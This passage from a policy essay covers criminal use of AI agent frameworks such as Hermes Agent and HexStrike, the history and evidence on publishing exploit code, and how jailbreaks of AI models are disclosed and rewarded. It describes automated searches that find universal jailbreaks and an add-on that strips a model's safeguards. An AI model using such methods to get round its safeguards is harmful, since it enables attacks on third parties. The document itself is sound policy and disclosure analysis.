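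In Carbonato, the framework's role is fairly clear, because the script had broken in before it installed the agent. In the other cases, Hermes Agent let the model run commands, remember earlier work and take orders from a phone. None of the reports compares it with another framework running the same model. An attacker who lost access to it could choose from more than 100 open-source alternatives, besides its thousands of forks. Replacing it would still take more work than replacing DSPy, whose basic function fits in a short loop. BabidiGhost, who could not find his own files, might not manage the switch alone, but he got his copy of Hermes Agent from other criminals, who probably could.

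As with DSPy, a ban would therefore probably remove only a small part of what attackers gain, while affecting a very large number of ordinary users. A ban would achieve more if unskilled people succeeded with Hermes Agent but failed with the other free frameworks, but none of the reports tested whether they do.

### Who wrote the reports, and which attackers they caught

Unit 42, SOCRadar, ThreatDown and Hunt.io all sell security products or belong to companies that do, so they benefit when readers worry about AI attacks. Unit 42 ends its report with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the threat. It also concludes that AI let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns, although the autonomous attacks compromised nothing. The evidence is better than how the companies present it, because the researchers worked from the attackers' own logs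 and files, and Unit 42 reported the failures in detail.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. In all four main cases, researchers got their evidence because an attacker had left a server or file store open to the internet. Careful attackers don't do that, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless ones. This sampling bias may make AI agents look like a tool for amateurs when skilled groups are using them too.

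*Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026), written by an analyst who tracks ransomware every day, describes a similar pattern. It reports that lower-tier crews are experimenting with AI attack frameworks, while affiliates of leading ransomware groups such as Akira and Qilin are "conspicuously absent". Established criminals may have little need for new software when their existing methods pay well. They may also be better at hiding what they use.

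### The NCSC's assessment

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* on 24 November that the UK's NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC has no product to sell and sees incidents across many sectors. It attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to freely available attack frameworks, combined with cheap open models or with illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The attackers worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC said good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

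NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is mainly about "agentic offensive frameworks", which it describes as software designed for red-teaming that attackers now use for their own ends. It names Artex as the most prominent, followed by five others, and does not list Hermes Agent. Its assessment therefore supports what the Hermes cases show about weak targets, but it is not evidence of how often attackers use general-purpose frameworks. The existence of six specialised frameworks does suggest that a criminal without Hermes Agent would have alternatives.

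According to the NCSC, the tools that these agents use offer nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. Criminals were scanning the internet for known flaws with simple scripts long before language models existed, and a competent one could probably have hit the Metabase servers that BabidiGhost attacked for a similar price. The agent's contribution was to let BabidiGhost, who lacked those skills, attack a thousand servers, which he could hardly have done by himself.

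A preventable attack can still add to the total harm. Good practice would have protected the 1,093 servers, but their owners had not followed it. A small town hall with a weak password may not be worth hours of an attacker's time, but there is little reason to skip it when an attack costs a few cents. The NCSC similarly warns that organisations now have less margin for error. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs and a co-author of the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. For now, defenders have one advantage because the frameworks make a lot of noise on a network and are easy to detect.

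The assessment may not hold for long. A further post from the agency on 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. Hermes Agent accepts almost any model, so its users, including criminals, can switch to a stronger one as soon as they get access to it, without changing the framework's code.

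## Publishing attack code: Metasploit, GitHub's 2021 rules and HexStrike AI

In the campaign that Unit 42 traced, Hermes Agent began with an exploit that a stranger had posted on GitHub. Security researchers have published attack code like this for decades. They argued for a long time over purpose-built attack tools, starting well before anyone connected such tools to a language model, and most of their profession now accepts the practice of publishing attack code.

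### The alarm over SATAN

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that scanned a network for security flaws, described each one it found and explained how to fix it. Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that every flaw SATAN looked for had already been published, but that few people apart from dedicated administrators knew where to find the information. One trade newspaper compared the release to mailing assault rifles to random homes.

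The two programmers gave defenders a head start. Under their schedule, preserved in Sun Managers' *Summary*, selected expert sites got access on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March, and everyone else on 5 April. The documentation became public on 15 March.

In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), Farmer recalled that his employer, Silicon Graphics, offered to let him release SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a product or drop it. He refused and left, though Brown reported that the company had fired him. Releasing SATAN only to customers would have been an early form of access control, with a vendor deciding who counted as a defender.

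The CERT Coordination Center, which helped organisations deal with break-ins, tested a pre-release version and published an advisory on what the program did. A poster on the mailing list Bugtraq could not understand the "mass hysteria", arguing that crackers had their own tools and similar programs had long been online. The poster was not neutral, as their own security guides were on the website of ISS, another scanner.

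Farmer observed in 2014 that the internet had survived the release of SATAN, despite predictions of disaster. He did not base this on a count of break-ins before and after the release, so SATAN may still have helped some intruders.

### Metasploit and the case for publication

Unlike SATAN, which only found weaknesses, Metasploit also exploited them. HD Moore released it in October 2003. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes his work at a small security firm whose penetration testers relied on a pile of open-source and semi-underground programs. Most public exploits were useless for professional work because they lacked basic information about when they would run. Moore collected 11 exploits in a common framework. Those who responded mostly told him it was a terrible idea or badly made. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, contained 19 exploits that the developers had rewritten from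 scratch.

The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in October 2009 and kept the framework free. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore recalled that in the early days many people had thought it should not be legal to use. He said it had about 33,000 users at the time of the sale and 200,000 to 300,000 a month within a year or two. Metasploit was still getting new versions in November 2026.

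Its defenders argue that penetration testers need current tools because they have to attack a system to show that a weakness is real. They also argue, as the Bugtraq poster did, that attackers already have such tools. In *Portrait*, a Linux.com profile, Moore said publication would always benefit defenders in the long term, though he expected many system administrators to see him as more useful to attackers. On The Decibel Podcast, he said software companies wanted to stop people sharing exploits, and he believed they would take security seriously only if researchers published widely.

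Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, summarises the opposing view that free tools arm attackers and spare them from having to develop their own, which would slow them down.

Moore's history weakens the claim that attackers have the tools anyway. If most public exploits worked badly before he and his colleagues rewrote them, the rewriting also helped any attacker who depended on public code. The claim is more convincing for skilled groups that write their own exploits than for beginners. The argument about pressure on software companies applies mainly to code that exposes a neglected flaw. A program that repackages well-known flaws, as SATAN did, creates much less pressure.

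### GitHub removes an exploit and rewrites its rules

Researchers now post much of their attack code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In March 2021 a researcher called Jang uploaded an exploit for Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but attackers were breaking into servers that lacked it. GitHub soon removed the code under its acceptable use policies. According to Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021), researchers protested that GitHub was policing legitimate research simply because it affected a Microsoft product.

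GitHub published draft rules on 29 April 2021. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) invited comments until 1 June. GitHub's chief security officer, Mike Hanley, distinguished actively harmful content from code "at rest" that supports research. SecurityWeek reported that the security community was unhappy with the draft. GitHub announced the final version on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The final rules explicitly permitted dual-use security research. The Daily Swig reported that they also added an appeals process.

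GitHub's rules still had this structure in mid-2026. GitHub allows code for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and assumes that the people who post it mean well. It forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malicious programs or controlling hijacked computers. Technical harm means overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. The ban applies only if there was no stated or implied dual-use purpose before the abuse began. GitHub's main acceptable use policy has the same condition.

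GitHub can still restrict dual-use code, but only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, and only to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses GitHub to distribute exploits or malware. It usually requires users to log in to access the code. It removes code only as a last resort, when requiring a login is impossible, as with a "gist", GitHub's format for short snippets. GitHub tries to contact the owner, keeps restrictions temporary where possible and does not try to remove every copy from the site. The owner can appeal. GitHub also recommends, but does not require, that owners label dangerous content and give a contact address for complaints.

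Under these rules GitHub would have less reason to delete an exploit like Jang's. It would first have to find that attackers' use of GitHub to distribute the code was "very widespread", and would normally put the code behind a login before considering removal. But the rules don't define "very widespread", and they are unlikely to reassure anyone who suspects GitHub of protecting Microsoft, because GitHub both decides when abuse has reached that level and runs the appeals process.

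Under the rules, GitHub does not have to judge whether each user is a red team or a criminal. Defenders need no exemption, because anyone may post and download the code. The drawback is that GitHub does nothing about most misuse, which takes place on users' own machines.

GitHub treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, differently, on the grounds that people use it mainly to install and run code, not for research. The same program could therefore be acceptable on GitHub but not on npm. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub proposed extending its dual-use reasoning to AI software that can make deepfakes. The policy would forbid actively harmful projects but leave code with legitimate uses available.

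### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

GitHub justifies its rules partly with the claim that publishing attack code benefits the security community overall. The largest dataset on this question comes from the seventh volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021). Kenna, which sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm.

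Cyentia examined almost 60,000 flaws added to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, between 2017 and 2020. It combined repair records from nearly 500 organisations with reports of attacks from security sensors. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, sensors had detected attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3 ÷ 6.5), but only about 2.6% of those without it (2.4 ÷ 93.5). Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread across six times as many organisations.

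Researchers and criminals are interested in the same flaws, so these ratios do not measure the effect of publication. If one flaw affects a mail server with 400,000 installations and another affects a laboratory program with 400, researchers will probably write an exploit for the mail server, and criminals will probably attack it even if the researchers never publish. Cyentia repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely, and the gap in activity grew to nearly 30 times, so the type of flaw does not explain the difference. The popularity of the software still could.

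Public exploit code may also make attacks easier to detect. Many sensors recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern typical of that exploit, and defenders can write a signature more easily when they have the code. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* mentions this possibility in its account of the previous volume.

Cyentia also found that attacks occurred an average of 98 days earlier, relative to the patch date, when exploit code came out before the patch than when it came out afterwards. The previous volume had put the difference at 47 days. Cyentia explained that the figure grows with the length of the period studied.

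Cyentia tested whether publishing attack code before a patch led to faster repairs or earlier detection signatures. Repairs took an average of 63 days when the code came first and 53 when the patch did, which counts against the claim that early publication forces faster repairs. Signatures also tended to arrive later when the code came first. Fewer than 0.2% of detections occurred on the first day of a signature, which suggests that the sensors were not simply revealing attacks that were already under way.

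The 98 days are weaker evidence that publication caused earlier attacks. Cyentia says it ruled out all other explanations, but it counted from the patch's release, so slow patching could account for some of the 98 days. Cyentia did not report how much. Suppose two flaws each have exploit code published 50 days after discovery and attacks beginning on day 60. If one vendor releases its patch on day 30 and the other on day 90, attacks start 30 days after the first patch but 30 days before the second. The second flaw, whose code came out before its patch, would then appear to have been attacked 60 days earlier, although the code and the attacks arrived on the same days for both.

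Cyentia recommended allowing more time between a patch and the release of exploit code, and praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, for waiting an extra 30 days before publishing full details. Such a delay does defenders little harm if they can test their systems by other means in the meantime. It might have made Jang wait longer after the patch, but it would not have stopped Jang from publishing.

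Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied a related question using alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that the discoverer announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013) found that after immediate disclosure, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more of the firms, but their total number was slightly lower. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) again found faster and wider attacks, but no effect on the total. The effect was greater when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

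Ransbotham and Mitra wrote in the LSE Business Review that their later study, which drew on 2.4 billion alerts, also found that attacks ended sooner after full disclosure. From this they inferred that defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier. Cyentia measured repairs directly and found that early exploit code did not speed them up, which is harder to reconcile with that inference. Both results can be true, since a firm can block an attack without installing a patch, and announcing a flaw is different from publishing a working exploit.

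Both studies were observational. Discoverers choose how to disclose a flaw, and they may announce it to everyone because the vendor is slow or attacks have already begun. The alerts also count attempts, not successful break-ins. About 600 of 1,000 attempts can succeed if they arrive when 60% of the targets are vulnerable, but only about 300 can if 30% are. The damage could therefore change a lot even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

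An earlier paper by Ransbotham used 400 million alerts to compare open-source with proprietary software. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports that attempts against open-source flaws came about three days sooner and reached roughly 50% more of the firms. Flaws with a published signature were also more likely to be attacked. Ransbotham suggested that attackers learned from the signatures how to exploit the flaws, which would mean that even purely defensive information can help an attacker. But companies that write signatures also prioritize flaws they expect attackers to use, which could explain the same pattern. Dave, of the security company Immunity, objected in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010) that Ransbotham needed much more analysis to support his conclusions.

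These studies concern individual flaws, whereas Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer looked at tools that attackers can reuse. As The Daily Swig reported in *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he searched for code from 80 open-source offensive projects in thousands of malware samples that security companies had linked to particular groups. He added 29 more tools from published reports. He found public tools in use at every level, from criminals who copied code without understanding it to government agencies. Programs for controlling a hijacked computer remotely were among the most popular.

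Litvak's method shows that these groups used public code, but not what they would have done without it. It covers only groups that companies had identified and does not count defenders who used the same projects. His explanation of the groups' motives is more useful for judging marginal risk. Criminals with limited resources save money by using free tools, so removing the tools would presumably raise their costs. Turla, one of the most sophisticated groups on the map, instead began intrusions with Metasploit because so many people use it that its traces do not identify anyone. Turla could presumably have written its own program, but that program would not have given it the same anonymity.

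Publication also gave defenders code to search for. Litvak turned the public code into signatures, and Intezer used this approach to find Lazarus group malware that almost no antivirus product had detected. Litvak still doubted whether publishing the more powerful tools was beneficial, and said there was no hard data on the benefits.

### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI, a free framework from August 2025, is a test of whether the norm that developed around Metasploit still works when a model operates the tools. It links language models to more than 150 security tools, so a user can state a goal and let the model choose which to run. It is a purpose-built attack tool with lawful uses. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* lists penetration testing and red-teaming among them.

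In early September, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that attackers had begun discussing HexStrike on underground forums within hours of its release. They wanted to use it against flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that manages traffic to company networks. The widely repeated claim that HexStrike cut the time for an attack to under ten minutes came from the attackers. Check Point did not measure it, and forum users have reasons to boast, especially if they have something to sell.

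iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* was careful to describe the evidence as screenshots of posts by "alleged" threat actors. Other accounts dropped the qualification. An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), states that attackers used HexStrike to break into systems within minutes. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent its official views, but a regulator who counted entries in the database would still count this one as a breach.

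Even if the ten-minute figure were accurate, speed alone would often add little. Cyentia found that when the patch came first, organisations needed 97 days to fix half of their vulnerable systems. At a steady rate, they would fix about 2% in three days, so an attacker who prepared in ten minutes instead of three days would find only about 2% more targets. For Google and Microsoft products, where organisations fixed half in about 22 days, the gain would be around 10%. Owners probably patch widely reported flaws faster, which would increase the gain. The saving in labour probably matters more, because one person can then attempt thousands of targets, as BabidiGhost did with Hermes Agent.

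HexStrike also changes the old case for publishing attack code. Metasploit's users had to know which exploit suited which target, but a model can now choose for them. The argument that attackers already have the tools still holds for HexStrike's 150 tools, but some attackers previously lacked the skill to combine them. Publishing HexStrike doesn't press software companies to fix flaws, because it reveals no new ones. The main remaining argument is that testers need it, which is a good argument if criminals use similar software. A tester who works only by hand cannot show a client how well its network would withstand an automated attack.

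Evidence from 2026 is stronger than the forum posts, though it concerns AI and public attack tools in general. By May 2026, MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), a catalogue page on how attackers get their software, listed an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used publicly available tools. This entry and the NCSC's November report both show that attackers use such software, but neither shows what they could have done without it.

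### Applying GitHub's rule to Hermes Agent

HexStrike fits easily within GitHub's rules, which allow dual-use code, because security testers can use it lawfully. The rules are less suited to Hermes Agent. Its makers did not publish it as security research and had no need to, since most of its users want help with spreadsheets or messages. The ban on supporting attacks would not cover it either, because it had a lawful purpose before anyone misused it.

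GitHub can restrict dual-use code during an attack, but it would have to show that abuse is very widespread and that the attack uses GitHub for distribution. A handful of published intrusions is little evidence of very widespread abuse for such a popular framework. Carbonato comes closest, because GitHub would be helping to deliver part of the attack if the botnet's script fetches Hermes Agent from the site. In the other cases, the operator installed the framework once and ran it elsewhere, so GitHub would have had almost nothing to interrupt.

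A login requirement might stop Carbonato's script for a while, since its automatic download would fail without an account. The botnet's owner could then host a copy on another server or switch to a fork. Lawful scripts that install Hermes Agent on company machines would fail too. If there were, hypothetically, two million lawful users and 200 criminals, the restriction would affect 10,000 lawful users for every criminal.

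GitHub could use the same power more effectively against narrower targets. If many attackers were downloading one exploit from one page, GitHub could put that page behind a login. This would affect few people besides security researchers, who could sign in. GitHub could also close a repository that served only to send orders to hijacked computers. In both cases it could see the misuse and stop it without restricting the framework.

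The jailbreaking add-on for Hermes Agent would be harder for GitHub to restrict. Removing a model's safeguards does not in itself cause downtime, data loss or any other technical harm on GitHub's list, even if a later attack does. The add-on also comes with the framework's normal download, so GitHub could not put it behind a login without restricting the whole project. Nous Research could move it to a separate repository, so that GitHub could restrict only the add-on if attackers began using it on a large scale.

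## Reporting jailbreaks: disclosure rules for flaws that cannot simply be patched

GitHub's rules apply to attack code that someone has already posted. Coordinated disclosure applies earlier, when a researcher has found a flaw and must decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. Security researchers and software companies developed the practice for ordinary software. AI companies have adopted parts of it for jailbreaks, although it is harder to apply to them than to ordinary software flaws.

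### The bargain for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a payroll program lets any employee read everyone else's payslips. Coordinated disclosure then has four steps:

1. **Private report.** The researcher tells the program's maker how to reproduce the flaw, and tells nobody else.
2. **Deadline.** The researcher and the maker agree on a publication date, often a few months away.
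3. **Patch.** The maker corrects the code and sends customers a new version.
4. **Publication.** The researcher describes the flaw publicly, which gives customers a reason to update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

The maker gets time to fix the program before criminals learn about the flaw. The researcher gets credit, and the deadline prevents the maker from burying the report. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform all of them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) notes that the CERT Coordination Center has done this since 1988 and argues that AI needs something similar.

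Many companies also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Some add a safe harbour. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes, describes a safe harbour as a clear statement that a company considers good-faith research authorised and will not take legal action over it.

AI companies largely accept this bargain for their ordinary software. OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company handles flaws that its models find in other people's software.

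### How jailbreaks differ

The maker of the payroll program can remove the flaw by correcting the code that checks who is asking for a payslip, but a model has no equivalent piece of code. Its provider can retrain it or adjust a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers, but either change may stop one wording of a jailbreak and miss another. A broader block also affects legitimate users. Anthropic gives its cybersecurity classifiers a "safety margin", which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin is wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

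Companies disagree about how far they can fix jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and quotes Google's explanation that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Piao and colleagues found, however, that only two vendors said they excluded AI flaws because they could not patch them. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. These counts cover all kinds of AI flaws, but they suggest that many vendors exclude such flaws because they do not consider them serious security problems.

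A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who informs only one company may therefore leave the others exposed.

A 90-day disclosure deadline loses most of its purpose with open-weight models. The developer can improve the next version, and companies that host the model can add filters, but neither can update the copies on private machines, which will be as vulnerable after 90 days as they were on the first day.

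Automated searches raise a further problem because they produce a method for finding flaws as well as the flaws themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Universal jailbreaks work across a wide variety of harmful requests. Even if a provider blocked every jailbreak found this way, another search might find more.

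The most useful report would probably describe the search, include a sample of its results and state how many attempts it needed. The provider could then change its safeguards and run the search again. In a hypothetical case where one attempt in 50 succeeded before the change and one in 400 afterwards, the flaw would still exist, but an attacker would need eight times as many attempts for each success.

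It is also unclear who should receive the report. The maintainers of DSPy would have nothing to fix, because an optimizer that raises a score for harmful output is working as designed. The providers of the tested models are the obvious recipients, but the same search might work on many models the researcher never tried.

### Shared reports and a clearinghouse

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes. Researchers would use standard flaw reports, developers would run broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbour, and a shared system would send each report to everyone affected.

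FLARE-AI, the same group's attempt to build the shared system, is a free online form with six required questions and up to 30 in total. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The researcher then gets a report in a standard format and can send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. By default the system keeps no copy, so it does not build up a store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

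Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The group also consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw, so a researcher could use it to report an automated search. Its effect on the number of reports or the speed of fixes is still unknown, and the group lists both as questions for future research. Developers can also ignore the reports they receive.

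Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. It would keep the details confidential for a limited time, then help the researcher publish. It would also publish statistics, including how long each developer took to fix reported jailbreaks. Both men have found jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from such a body.

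### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Vendors rarely accepted jailbreak reports under the policies that Piao and colleagues had collected by August 2025. Of the 264 vendors they studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting any flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven vendors mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them.

The largest developers had gone in different directions by August 2026:

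| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for biological risks, by application; the public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, with possible exceptions | The private bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons-related | Private bounty, by application or invitation | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
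| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No coordinated process |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No coordinated process |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | No coordinated process |

OpenAI's terms show how strongly the expectation that flaws can be patched still shapes these programmes. When OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks but said it might reward other flaws that led directly to user harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A serious jailbreak with no clear fix would not meet the second condition.

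Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, by contrast, the lack of a fix can raise the rating. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 overall, so the scale partly measures marginal risk. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but would score 0 now that every scanner detects it.

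OpenAI's private bounty pays well but requires secrecy. In July OpenAI (2026) made it an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety test. The April terms in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the non-disclosure agreement. Such terms remove the disclosure deadline, which is the researcher's main protection against a company that does nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether researchers bound by these agreements may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw.

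Secrecy about a jailbreak's details is easy to defend when the prompt could help someone make a biological weapon, but there is less reason to hide that the jailbreak existed and that the company took five months to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. These rules would preserve most of the protection that secrecy provides, because an attacker learns little from a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works.

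Anthropic set up the more open channel for Fable 5 after the US government suspended access to the model over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that Anthropic's cyber rules are looser than its weapons rules because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but severity could also be a factor, since a published biological jailbreak might do more lasting damage than a cyber one.

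They also write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak. This is too strong for Anthropic, whose bounty policy, published in May 2026, gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks but does not pay for them. Emailed reports may still go unanswered. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them, but they do not show that this is why SpaceXAI did not respond further.

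People who find jailbreaks can also enter contests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

### The legal position in the United States

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the policy does not affect civil lawsuits and gives researchers no firm assurance against liability.

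The policy does not fit jailbreaks well. A researcher who types prompts into their own account may not be gaining unauthorised access. If a prosecutor argued otherwise, the researcher would want to call the jailbreak a security flaw, but many companies classify jailbreaks as content problems. The department's announcement now carries a standard notice that archived material may be outdated, but this does not show that the policy has changed.

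Contracts are a more immediate risk. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, including jailbreaking, so researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws offered one, compared with 18% of those that did not mention them. Even a policy with a safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy protects people who follow its rules for vulnerability research, but jailbreaks are out of scope, and Anthropic alone judges whether someone has followed the rules.

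Copyright law adds some uncertainty because it forbids people to bypass technical locks on protected works, including software. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024, the Librarian refused one for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office reasoned that most of the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from companies' terms rather than this law. The refusal did not make jailbreaking illegal, but it left researchers without the assurance they wanted. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

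In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that it also covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour, which would help jailbreak researchers. The safe harbour is voluntary, so it does not protect researchers who test models from companies that have not adopted it.

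No company can promise to protect researchers who hold some kinds of evidence. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing sexual images of children may be a crime, even when a researcher has saved them to document a flaw. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept reports involving such images and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

### What to publish about an automated attack

A researcher who has automated an attack on safeguards has several options after informing the affected companies. The first is to publish all the code immediately. Anyone can then check the result and test their own model, but attackers get the code on the same day.

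Another option is to publish the code after a delay. For example, if providers used a 60-day delay to cut an attack's success rate on their hosted models from 50% to 5%, the attack would work 90% less often against those models once the code was public. The delay would not protect open-weight copies, where the success rate would still be 50%.

Researchers can also publish only the results. MLCommons, an industry group, did something similar in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which reported that none of the systems tested earned the top safety grade but did not name the systems. Readers could see that the problem was common but not which products to avoid.

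The remaining option is to give the code only to vetted people. To select participants for its private bounty, OpenAI asks for their name, affiliation and experience. A similar check would let established red teams work with attack code, but it might exclude students and small developers without an institutional affiliation. A single leak would also make the code public.

The case for full release is that it lets outsiders check results and reaches people whom private reports miss. An outsider who sees only a success rate cannot tell whether an attack worked or merely fooled an unreliable automatic judge, the problem that *A Coin Flip for Safety* exposed. Small developers and people who run open-weight models may not receive private reports, so they depend on publication. Public code also makes it harder for a company to understate a flaw and helps developers test new defences against automated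 attacks.

The first argument for withholding details of a jailbreak is that, when a flaw can never be fully fixed, any release comes while systems are still vulnerable. The harm may also accumulate. In *Claudini*, agents recombined published methods, and each complete release gives agents more methods to recombine, even for attackers who do not understand them. Releasing a working prompt is riskier still, because anyone can paste it into a chatbot without knowing how to run a search for one.

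Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has expected authors to share code and data by default and to justify anything they hold back. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors what safeguards they have in place when they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. Neither rule specifies how long researchers should wait before releasing an automated attack or who should get the code.

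The nonprofit evaluator Transluce adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities if a specific and feasible fix exists. Transluce generally gives developers of publicly available systems no more than 60 days before it publishes, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also inform other companies whose models could have the same flaw, and it can withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models. Its agreements with developers can override these rules, so a non-disclosure agreement could still prevent publication.

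Transluce may also withhold some attack prompts even from its reports to developers, so it can later check whether a fix works on examples the developer has not seen. The shop in the DSPy example used its 50 unseen messages in the same way. Withholding prompts is useful when an automated search found them, because a provider might otherwise block only the reported prompts and leave the search as effective as before.

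How much researchers achieve by withholding material depends on what is already public. Researchers who repeat the DSPy study by Shamsi and colleagues could keep back their scoring function and the prompts they found, but a competent programmer could write another function and run the search again. Keeping the prompts private would still stop people who can't do that. Withholding code would achieve more for a new method that performs much better than the published ones and is hard to reconstruct from a description. In that case, it seems better to give affected providers and independent testers early access and delay public release than to release the method immediately, provided the delay has a fixed end.

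## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

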